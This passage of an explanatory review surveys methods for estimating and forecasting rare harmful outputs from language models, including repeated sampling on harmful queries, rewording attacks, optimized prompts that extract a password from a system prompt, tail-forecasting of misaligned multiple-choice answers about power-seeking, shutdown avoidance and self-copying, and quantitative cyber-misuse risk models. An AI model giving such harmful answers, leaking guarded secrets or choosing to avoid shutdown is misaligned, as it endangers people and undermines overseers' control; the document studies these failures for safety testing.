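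Splitting also depends on an assumption about how the activations are distributed. In a small test on the hardest inputs, assuming a bell curve gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 92% of tokens, while assuming a curve with much heavier tails gave none that low. Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as recombination, and some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any real text.

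Even 4.3 billion inputs are barely enough to check these estimates. A token with a probability of one in a billion would appear about four times, so its reference value has an error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the least reliable reference values, splitting no longer had a clear overall lead when all errors were weighted equally, though it still did better when rarer tokens were given more weight. Nobody has shown that the results hold for large models or for prompts people would actually write.

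### Harmful answers after 10,000 tries

Users mostly care about whole answers, and a bad answer can be worded in many ways. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a public collection of requests that a safe model should refuse. None of the queries used a *jailbreak*, a trick for getting past a model's safety training. The models answered each query 10,000 times at the usual temperature, and another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

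For comparison, each model also gave one *greedy* answer to each query, always choosing its likeliest next token.

| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to only about five of the 313 queries, but with repeated sampling it answered almost three-quarters of them harmfully at least once. It responded harmfully to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B when each query was sampled only a few times, but to more after 1,000 answers per query. For the queries that produced nothing harmful in 10,000 tries, the $3/n$ rule still allows a risk of up to about one in 3,300 per answer.

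As with pass^k, repeated tries magnify the judge's mistakes. One false alarm per 10,000 answers would make a harmless model appear to fail on 63% of queries. But the judge found nothing harmful in Olmo-3-7B's answers to 82% of the queries, so false alarms can have affected at most 18% of them for that model. If the judge is about as accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, most of the 74% is real. Missed harm is harder to rule out, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model might do harm that a judge doesn't recognise.

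These percentages also don't distinguish a query that fails once in 10,000 tries from one that fails half the time. To measure this difference, Angell and colleagues estimated each query's failure probability by importance sampling, using a version of each model that they had altered internally to refuse less often. They kept the altered version close to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities and switching to the original partway through an answer. They chose the settings on a tenth of the queries, then used the same altered version of each model for all queries.

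For most queries, 1,000 answers from the altered model gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original. Overall, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This reduction is useful but much smaller than the 10,000-fold reduction in the worked example, where the alteration raised the probability of every failure equally.

They give the example of using 500 samples to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. Their check is weak at that level because they compared the two methods only on queries with at least one harmful answer in the plain sample of 10,000. A query with a true risk of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, the plain sample puts its risk at one in 10,000 or more, at least ten times too high. Even a query with ten harmful answers in 10,000 has a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison is therefore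 good evidence for risks near 1%, but not for much rarer ones.

Angell and colleagues also tested two models on harmless but leading questions, 20 for *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 for invented facts. One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for sycophancy, which was rarer.

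This method requires access to a model's parameters, so a developer can apply it to its own model, but an outside tester who can only send prompts and read answers cannot. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that do not write out their reasoning first. For a long conversation, the weight would be the product of the weights of all the model's turns. They give this formula but did not test it, and keeping such weights even would probably be much harder than for one answer.

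### The same request in other words

A per-prompt failure probability applies only to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3, a model from xAI, to reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. The rewordings often changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For one query about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%.

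That example is the most harmful of 25 rewordings, and the highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to be too high. But plain sampling confirmed the general effect. Angell and colleagues took 100 queries, sampled 100 answers to each original and 100 to its worst rewording, and measured the share of queries that produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording raised that share from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

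The very low estimates for the original wordings deserve more suspicion. One of them, for Phi-4, is about five in a trillion. An estimate this small can mean that the model almost never fails, or that the altered model failed in ways the original hardly ever would. In the second case, the original may fail more often than estimated, in ways that the sampling missed.

Angell and colleagues conclude that tests need to cover variation in both prompts and answers, and they use their estimates to forecast the worst case among new prompts.

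### Failures that the altered model misses

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, a different research group (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) later reran the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per estimate. Averaged over five repeats, the estimates were off by 31% for disinformation, 44% for hate and harassment, and 129% for illegal goods.

Plain sampling would probably have done better. The reference rates were about 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, and the average of five plain batches of this size would typically be off by about 9%, 7% and 28% of those rates. But the rerun may not have been a fair test, because importance sampling can hardly reduce the number of samples needed unless the altered model fails much more often than the original. In the first two categories the altered model gave harmful answers less often than the original, and in the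 third it gave them in about 0.4% of samples. The rerun is stronger evidence that the method is hard to set up than that it doesn't work when set up well.

Liu and colleagues propose a method related to splitting that uses only the original model. At set points during generation, the program groups unfinished answers by the model's internal state. It then continues about the same number of answers from each group, copying answers in small groups and dropping some from large ones. It weights the continued answers so that each group's total weight stays the same, which keeps the estimate correct on average however the tester forms the groups.

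The method's efficiency still depends on choosing good groups. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries. The best version of the method needed about half as many samples as plain sampling, while a version that grouped unfinished stories only by their current toxicity needed more than twice as many. A story's opening sentences often give little sign of how it will end, so early toxicity scores are poor predictors of which stories will become toxic.

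Another of their experiments shows how an altered model can miss failures. They set up each method for a strict definition of a toxic story, then reused the same samples to estimate the rate under a looser one. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low, because the altered model had concentrated on the most toxic stories. Three versions of Liu and colleagues' method were off by about 1% to 2%. A developer that widens its definition of harm after a test may therefore need to run importance sampling again.

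Yang and colleagues try to reduce under-coverage while building the altered model. They train it to fail more often and penalize it for drifting too far from the original, so that it is less likely to settle on a few easy ways of failing. The training needs no examples of the failure, but it needs a signal that shows which answers are closer to a failure. If the signal doesn't reflect some kind of failure, the penalty can't restore coverage of it.

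They tested this method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, using GPT-2 Small and a version of Google's Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. In the main test, an answer counted as a "failure" if it contained a chosen token. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method needed on average over 800 times less computation than plain sampling, including the computation used for training.

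The individual estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average. Such an estimate can distinguish one in 10 million from one in 10 billion, but not from one in 50 million. The 800-fold saving also may not carry over to failures that need a judge, because a harmful plan would give the training a much less clear signal than a chosen token does.

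### One in a hundred trillion

The rarest outputs in this research come from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, ICML 2026). The method starts with a complete text and repeatedly regenerates part of it. It accepts or rejects each change at random, favoring changes that make a measured property more extreme, and later corrects for this bias.

Dorman and colleagues generated 8 million texts and found some with properties that they estimate would occur once in a hundred trillion samples. Plain sampling would need about 12 million times as many texts to produce one on average. But the experiments measured the readability of a small model's stories, and readability can change gradually as the text changes. There may be no such gradual path to a harmful act.

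Nobody can check a probability of one in a hundred trillion by plain sampling either. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities, it found none rarer than about one in 100,000. They attribute this to the method's small changes from one text to the next, which make it hard to get from one kind of failure to another. This explanation is plausible, even though they were testing a competitor to their own method.

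Dorman and colleagues distinguish *estimating* how often a rare event happens from *exploring* what it looks like. Their method can be useful for exploration even if its probabilities are wrong. A developer with 100 examples of a rare failure can look for a common cause and fix it without knowing the exact rate.

### The claim of 30 times fewer rollouts

In the forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri say they can estimate how often a model complies with harmful requests from a thirtieth of the usual number of runs. They blend Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with a version that has had its refusals removed. Blends that are mostly the altered version comply often. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's share increases, so they measure the rate in those blends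 and extend the line to the original model.

Extending the line to the original model can magnify small errors. Suppose a tester sees 10 complying answers in 100 when the original makes up 50% of the blend, and 1 in 100 when it makes up 70%. A line through these points gives about 1 in 3,200 for the original model. If 2 answers had complied at 70% instead of 1, the estimate would be about 1 in 560. Pernice and Aranguri reduce this sensitivity by fitting the line to more than two points where they can. They acknowledge that the straight line is only an observed pattern and might not hold elsewhere.

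Their test also doesn't measure the error of the estimated rate. They took prompts on which the model never complied in 100 runs and split them into those on which it complied at least once in 100,000 runs and those on which it never did. They scored each method by the chance that it would give a random prompt from the first group a higher estimate than a random prompt from the second. A method whose estimates were all ten times too high would get the same score as one whose estimates were exact.

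The grouping is also uncertain, because a prompt with a true rate of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of never producing compliance in 100,000 runs, which would place it with the safer prompts. Pernice and Aranguri plot some of their predictions beside measured rates but don't report an overall error.

The result supports the narrower claim that, on this one model, their method sorted risky prompts from safer ones with up to 30 times fewer runs. It also beat importance sampling, but they don't describe trying to bring the altered model closer to the original, which Angell and colleagues had done. The 30-fold figure therefore can't be compared directly with Angell and colleagues' 10- to 20-fold saving. A developer could still use the method to choose which prompts to test with 100,000 plain runs.

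## Can a small test forecast the worst case in deployment?

A tester can estimate failure probabilities only for prompts that already exist. Users will write others, and one may be far worse than any in the test. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes that a typical evaluation has thousands of examples, while a deployed model may process billions of queries every day. A tester with 1,000 prompts can't observe the worst of 100,000, but can measure how steeply the risk rises among the worst of the 1,000 and assume the trend continues. *Extreme value theory*, the mathematics of how the largest values in a sample behave, gives some guidance on when that assumption is reasonable. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records.

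### Three shapes for the largest value

The largest of $n$ independent values from one distribution can be shifted and rescaled by amounts that depend on $n$. If the result converges to a fixed distribution as $n$ grows, that distribution can have only three shapes, and the tail of the original distribution determines which one. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett described the three shapes in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko completed the proof in 1943.

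| Limiting shape | Cumulative probability | Tail of the original values | Example | Effect on the example's 1-in-$n$ level when $n$ grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | $\exp(-e^{-x})$ | Falls off roughly exponentially | Exponential | Rises by a fixed amount |
| Fréchet | $\exp(-x^{-\alpha})$, $x>0$ | Falls off as a power | Pareto | Rises by a fixed factor |
| Reverse Weibull | $\exp(-(-x)^{\alpha})$, $x<0$ | Stops at a maximum | Uniform | Closes 90% of the gap to the maximum |

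A single maximum uses very little of a sample, so analysts often fit all the values above a high threshold $u$. If the threshold is high enough, the excess over it approximately follows a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

$$P(X>u+y\mid X>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ sets the shape. A positive $\xi$ gives a Fréchet tail, and a negative $\xi$ gives a tail that ends at a maximum value. As $\xi$ approaches zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, the exponential tail that goes with the Gumbel shape.

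The choice of tail shape can matter more than the data. If an analyst knows only the 90th and 99th percentiles of the computer service's monthly losses, 684 and 3,277, the forecast for the 99.99th depends on the assumed tail. An exponential tail adds 2,593 for each factor of ten in rarity, which gives 8,463. A power-law tail multiplies the loss by 4.8 each time, which gives about 75,000. The true value is about 26,500. The losses are lognormal, and although a lognormal distribution belongs to the Gumbel group, it approaches its exponential limit so slowly that the exponential forecast is less than a third of the true value.

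### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply this theory to the per-prompt failure probability. The tester draws $m$ prompts from the same population as the prompts expected in deployment. For each one, the tester estimates the failure probability $p$, by repeated sampling or a cheaper method such as importance sampling, and converts it to a score:

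$$\psi=-\log(-\log p).$$

The logarithms are natural. A straight line through the probabilities themselves would eventually pass 1, but the score has no upper limit. The score is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, −1.53 for 1%, 0.37 for 50% and 2.25 for 90%.

The tester then keeps the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score marks roughly the top 0.1% of prompts and the tenth-highest marks the top 1%. If the scores have an exponential tail, the logarithm of the share $S$ of prompts above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises:

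$$\log S=a\psi+b.$$

The tester finds $a$ and $b$ by least squares, then solves for the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds:

$$Q(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}.$$

Suppose the line passes through a score of −2.0 at the top 1% of prompts and −1.5 at the top 0.1%. Then $a$ is −4.605, $b$ is −13.816, and the score rises by 0.5 for every tenfold drop in the fraction of prompts.

| Share of prompts with a higher score | Score | Failure probability | Basis |
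|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0 | 37% | Forecast |

No prompt in the test failed much more than 1% of the time, yet the forecast for the worst prompts in 100,000 is nearly one answer in five. (Jones and colleagues' preprint has the opposite sign on $b$ in the last formula, apparently a misprint. In this example it would give a failure probability above 99%.)

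Jones and colleagues chose the double logarithm partly by analogy with training. As developers train a language model with more computation, the logarithm of its loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation, and the loss is $-\log p$ for the correct text. Searching more prompts for the worst one is also a kind of optimization, so they expected $-\log p$ to fall in the same way. The analogy is a reason to try the formula, but the evidence for it has to come from tests.

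The forecast is sensitive to both the data and the assumed shape of the tail. If the score at the top 0.1% were −1.4 instead of −1.5, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would be 30%, and at −1.6 it would be 11%. The exponential tail assumes that $\xi$ is exactly zero. Ten prompts can't confirm this, because the usual standard error of $\xi$ estimated from ten values above a threshold is about 0.3. Starting from the same −2.0 with the same initial slope, a $\xi$ of −0.3 would give a forecast of 2%, and a $\xi$ of 0.3 would give 95%.

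### How close the forecasts came

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine topics involving biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts on each. They then measured how four Anthropic models responded: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

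This test used proxies for harmful answers. For each topic, Jones and colleagues wrote one short sentence containing the dangerous information and calculated the probability that a model would produce exactly that sentence. In some tests they used only the probability of the sentence's key word, given the words before it. A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate either probability, however small, without sampling any answers. But a model can phrase the same information in many other ways, so the probability of one sentence may be tiny even for a model that readily reveals the information.

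When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% were. The 86% may be partly due to luck. For three of the four test sizes, the average error was lower at 90,000 prompts than at any smaller deployment size, although larger deployments should be harder to forecast. The 100,000 prompts per topic also allowed only one forecast of this size for each topic and model.

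The average log error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average.

For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which assumes that $-\log p$ is lognormal. They also compared how well the two methods forecast the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen level, and the chance of at least one failure when each of $n$ prompts gets a single answer. That chance can be high even if no prompt is especially dangerous, just as most searches can be slow even if each server rarely is.

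| Forecast quantity | Average log error, Gumbel-tail | Average log error, lognormal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highest failure probability among $n$ prompts | 1.7 (a factor of 50) | 2.4 (a factor of 250) |
| Share of prompts above a chosen failure probability | 0.8 (a factor of 6) | 3.7 (a factor of 4,500) |
| Chance of at least one failure in $n$ answers | 1.3 (a factor of 20) | 2.5 (a factor of 330) |

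The lognormal fit underestimated the highest failure probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. Increasing the test from 100 prompts to 1,000 cut the Gumbel-tail method's typical error from a factor of about 105 to 22, but cut the lognormal fit's only from about 260 to 210. The extra data did little to improve the lognormal fit's estimate of the tail because most of the scores it uses come from ordinary prompts.

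Much of the remaining error comes from which prompts happen to be in the test. When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts from many random test sets, the Gumbel-tail method's log error in forecasting the share of prompts fell by half. A tester with only one set can't average forecasts this way, and the method gives no interval to show how far the forecast might be off.

### Sampled answers and misaligned choices

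Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 real answers to each of 10,000 prompts. They counted an answer as a failure if it contained the key word anywhere. The method's forecasts for the worst prompt had an average log error of 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest value in the test set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, a factor of three. When the worst prompt's failure rate was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the method forecast the rise above 50% in 75% of cases.

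This is better evidence than the single sentences, though an answer can contain a key word without being useful. The error is also small partly because the probabilities were high. A forecast of 60% for a prompt that fails 90% of the time has a log error of only 0.18.

Sampling also makes the estimates differ by chance, so the ten highest can look like the start of a rising tail even if all the prompts are equally risky.

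In another experiment, Jones and colleagues varied the *system prompt*, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. They generated 100,000 system prompts, for jobs such as sales or medicine, and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability of the misaligned choice under any system prompt.

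According to Anthropic's summary, the average error in that probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal fit. The errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18 when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Neither method was clearly better for averages and similar combinations over ten questions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it would do in an open-ended task.

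Forecasts this rough can still help a tester decide where to search. Jones and colleagues compared two models for writing attack prompts, a cheap one that could write many and an expensive one that could write fewer but better ones. Choosing by forecast identified the more productive model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

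None of these experiments extrapolated more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues argue that the same line needs extending only a little further to reach billions of prompts, but a billion prompts is six orders of magnitude more than 1,000. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same population, while users' prompts after release may come from a different one. They suggest updating the forecast as data from real use accumulates, which would shorten the extrapolation and might reveal a change in the population.

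### The forecast is not a ceiling

$Q(n)$ is the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds on average. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, point out that the worst of $n$ prompts will therefore exceed it with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac1n\right)^n\approx63\%.$$

Even if the line is exactly right, a developer who reads "19%" as the worst failure probability to expect among 100,000 prompts will more often than not see a higher one. To find a level with only a 5% chance that any of the 100,000 prompts exceeds it, the tester has to extend the line to about one prompt in 1.95 million, which raises the figure in the example from 19% to 42%.

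If Jones and colleagues' forecasts had matched $Q(n)$ exactly, the worst prompt would have exceeded them 63% of the time. It exceeded them only 34% of the time, so the forecasts must usually have been above $Q(n)$. Schwarzer and Niekum show that part of this upward bias comes from the fitting method and would appear even if the tail were perfectly exponential.

Least squares treats the scores as exact and puts all the error in the logarithm of the share, although the scores vary by chance. This flattens the line, so the forecast score rises about a third too fast as $n$ grows. With ten scores and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the forecast is too high by an average of 2.1 units. One unit is the true rise in score when $n$ grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). Schwarzer and Niekum ran a million simulated forecasts for each of several deployment sizes, and the average errors matched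 their calculations.

In the worked example, one unit is 0.22. If the true score at one prompt in 100,000 is −0.5, the average forecast will be about −0.04, which corresponds to a failure probability of 35% when the true probability is 19%. This error overstates the risk, which partly makes up for the fact that $Q(n)$ is not a ceiling.

The forecast's upward bias grows if the tail falls off faster than an exponential, and shrinks or reverses if the tail is heavier. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each of several scores, they used 5,000 conversations to forecast the highest score among 50,000. An exponential tail would have given an average overestimate of 0.8 units. For the rated toxicity of the text, the average overestimate was about 2.5 units, probably because that score has a maximum and the line continues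 past it. For the negative total log-probability of the text, the forecast was 0.7 units too low on average. A correction that improves forecasts for one measure of risk could therefore worsen them for another.

### When the test misses a type of failure

Anthropic compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold the deeper water is. But in summer, many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply within a few metres, and measurements above that layer don't show it. A rare type of failure can make a forecast from test prompts wrong in the same way.

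Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that makes the model fail every time, and the other prompts follow the worked example. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing the trick, while a deployment with 100,000 prompts will include it about ten times. The forecast will usually be near 19% or 35%, but the true worst case is 100%. The ten highest scores may still lie neatly along a line, because they all come from ordinary prompts. By the $3/n$ rule, a test would need about 30,000 prompts to reliably include the trick.

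Schwarzer and Niekum show how this kind of omission can outweigh the usual overestimate and make the forecast too low. A generalized Pareto fit can describe a heavier tail than the straight line can, but it also has no data on a type of failure that never appeared in the test. If one or two prompts of the rare type are in the test, they can change the line's slope sharply, so repeated tests of the same size may give very different forecasts.

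### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose making the forecasts more accurate by changing the model. They repeatedly split a pool of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, fit the line to the test set, and compare its forecasts with the highest scores in the deployment set. They then adjust the model to reduce the squared difference. On its own, this training often makes a model more predictable by making it fail more, so they block any adjustment that would raise the risk on a prompt. They also add a penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

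They tried this on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model whose system prompt contained a password and an instruction never to reveal it. The failure probability was the chance that the model's next token would be the password. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimized by a search program, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 contained about three.

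On passwords that the training had not used, the squared log error for the worst prompt fell by a factor of about 60. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of more than 50 before the training and less than two after it. Training the model directly to leak less made it about as safe, but improved the forecasts by a factor of less than 20 and changed the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts over 100 times as much as the first method did.

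The benefit was much smaller on the larger Qwen3-8B. Over three repeats, the squared error fell by a factor of 1.44, with a standard error of 0.24, so the true improvement could be close to nothing. The larger model's forecasts were already better, which left less to gain.

Schwarzer and Niekum also trained a program to cross a small grid, where about one layout in 650 was full of traps. Their method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, about the same as direct training. After a simple correction to both sets of forecasts, their method reduced the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for direct training.

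The final tests in both experiments used new passwords and layouts, but the training pools already contained the same rare types of failure, optimized attacks and dense traps. The results therefore show that developers can make forecasts account for a rare type of failure they already know about. They are not evidence that the training helps with a type nobody has found, which is the more worrying case.

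### New wordings of known requests

Angell and colleagues made a forecast without assuming any shape for the tail. They split the prompts from their rewording experiment at random, with 30% in a test set and 70% in a deployment set. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test prompts with a failure probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

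If 1% of the test prompts fail more than a tenth of the time, for example, then 300 new prompts have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Angell and colleagues report that these forecasts closely matched the results in the deployment set at several values of $\tau$.

Their forecast estimates the risk of any harmful answer, which is closer to what a developer needs than the probability of one fixed sentence. But their task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. Each request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request in the deployment set also had rewordings in the test set. The result supports forecasts about new wordings of known requests, but provides little evidence about new kinds of request. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times as large as the test set. And because the probabilities in both sets came from the same altered models, any kind of failure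 those models missed would be missing from both the forecast and the results used to check it.

The formula also can't forecast anything worse than the worst test prompt. For any $\tau$ above that prompt's failure probability, $F(\tau)$ is 1, so the forecast chance of exceeding $\tau$ is zero, however large $n$ is. Forecasting a higher failure probability requires an assumption about the tail, such as the straight line Jones and colleagues use. Angell and colleagues suggest that their probability estimates could replace the proxies in that method, but they did not test the combination.

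## Can the harm from a dangerous capability be stated as a percentile?

A developer could know exactly how often its model would give harmful answers to the worst prompts in 100,000 and still not know how much damage those answers would do. The people who receive them may never act on them, may fail at a later step, or may already have had the same information. To state the harm as a percentile, an analyst has to model what happens between the answer and any damage.

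### Capability thresholds and if-then rules

AI developers usually don't state the harm from a dangerous capability as a percentile. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), the leading companies' safety frameworks generally include tests of capabilities that could lead to serious harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe the usual approach as "if-then", meaning that the developer applies certain safeguards if a test shows a certain level of a dangerous capability. A hypothetical rule might require the developer to restrict access before release if a model can guide an untrained person through an attack on a power grid.

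A threshold like this is a fixed scenario, like the largest pipe break in the nuclear cooling rule. The developer can decide in advance how to respond, without data on how likely anyone is to attempt the attack or succeed.

But the developer never estimates the risk, so it can't tell how much the safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are enough. Murray and colleagues also object that testing capabilities separately ignores how they interact. A model just below the thresholds for writing malicious software and for writing deceptive emails might help an attacker more than a model that exceeds only one of them. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, add that the frameworks use coarse categories, lack numerical thresholds and rely mostly on the developers' own evaluations. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk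 Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, say that a capability score is an input to a risk model and should not be mistaken for its output.

### Attackers, attempts, success and damage

For deliberate misuse, a simple risk model multiplies four factors:

$$\text{expected annual harm}=N\times A\times P\times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ is how many attempts each makes in a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the average damage from a success. The table uses invented figures.

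| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attackers | 200 | 240 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 14 | × 1.4 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
| Average damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 | × 1 |
| Expected annual harm | $20 million | $50.4 million | × 2.52 |

Each increase is modest, but together they multiply the expected harm by two and a half. A test that measured only the chance of success would show a rise of 50%. For each type of attack, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates the difference between the two totals, which is $30.4 million here, and then adds up the differences. The subtraction excludes harm that would have happened without AI.

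### Three cautious guesses multiplied together

Analysts rarely know any of these factors well. A cautious analyst might set each one at a high percentile and multiply them, but the result is far more extreme than it looks.

Take three independent factors, each lognormal with a 95th percentile ten times its median. Setting all three at the 95th percentile gives 1,000 times the median harm. To find the true percentiles of the product, the analyst adds the variances of the logarithms. Each logarithm has a standard deviation of $\ln 10/1.645$, or 1.40, so the product's is $1.40\sqrt3$, or 2.42. The product's own 95th percentile is then

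$$e^{1.645\times2.42}=10^{\sqrt3}\approx54$$

times the median. The cautious analyst's figure of 1,000 is at about the 99.8th percentile, with roughly one chance in 460 of a worse result. With four such factors, the analyst would get 10,000 times the median instead of 100.

The same effect made the high-cost Social Security scenario so extreme, and it depends on the factors being independent. A more capable AI might raise the number of attackers, their attempts and their success rate together. If the logarithms of each pair of factors had a correlation of 0.5, the product's 95th percentile would be about 280 times the median. With perfect correlation it would be 1,000 times the median, and the cautious analyst would be right.

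As with the computer service's losses, the average harm is well above the median. With three independent factors, it is 19 times the median and falls at about the 89th percentile, so even the average is a fairly pessimistic figure.

### SaferAI's nine cyberattack models

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published nine risk models for cyberattacks, developed at the research organisation SaferAI. The attacks range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, they first estimated the four factors in a world without useful AI, using industry data, government data and case studies.

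In the models, an attack succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the step before. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use, such as gaining access to a network or moving from one machine to another.

They then used two published tests to link the factors to what an AI can do. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. For a given task, an estimator assumes that attackers have an AI that can solve it and every easier task, then estimates a factor such as the number of attackers.

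Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one model of ransomware attacks on small companies. They took part in a *Delphi study*, in which experts make separate estimates, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. The full task required 50 estimates from each expert, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two.

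Because this takes weeks or months, Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for the other eight models. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo program combines the estimates. It fits a probability distribution to each one, and in each run it picks an expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the factors. Using one expert per run keeps the same person's pessimistic estimates together. But the program appears to draw each expert's factors independently. If a capable AI would raise several factors at once, the upper percentiles will be too low.

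Seven of the nine models gave higher expected losses with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The losses rose further with a hypothetical AI that could solve everything in both tests. No single factor was the main cause across the models.

Losses fell in the other two models, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. One reason was that the simulated experts thought current AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues give another, which comes from how the program calculates averages. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it uses a curve whose mean is

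$$\frac{a+4m+b}{6},$$

where $a$ is the minimum, $m$ the most likely value and $b$ the maximum. Values of 1, 2 and 15 give a mean of 4. If a simulated expert leaves the most likely value at 2 but lowers the maximum to 6, the mean falls to 2.5. The simulated experts often gave much narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI. Part of the apparent reduction in harm may therefore reflect only greater confidence.

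### Where the spread comes from

In almost all the models, the range of possible losses widened as the assumed AI became more capable. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so much of it would remain even if one factor were known exactly.

The human experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. They may have been less sure what a more advanced AI would do. But a probability can't exceed 1, which also limits how far apart two experts' estimates can be.

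For ransomware against small companies, the human estimates were so skewed that the mean loss was above the 75th percentile. In a lognormal distribution, this happens only when the 95th percentile is more than nine times the median. The human estimates had heavier tails as AI capability rose, while the simulated estimates showed no clear pattern.

For this model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates implied much larger increases in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts sometimes even expected less harm from an AI that could solve a harder task, although they had been told it could also solve all the easier ones. Their estimates are a weak basis for the upper percentiles of the other eight models.

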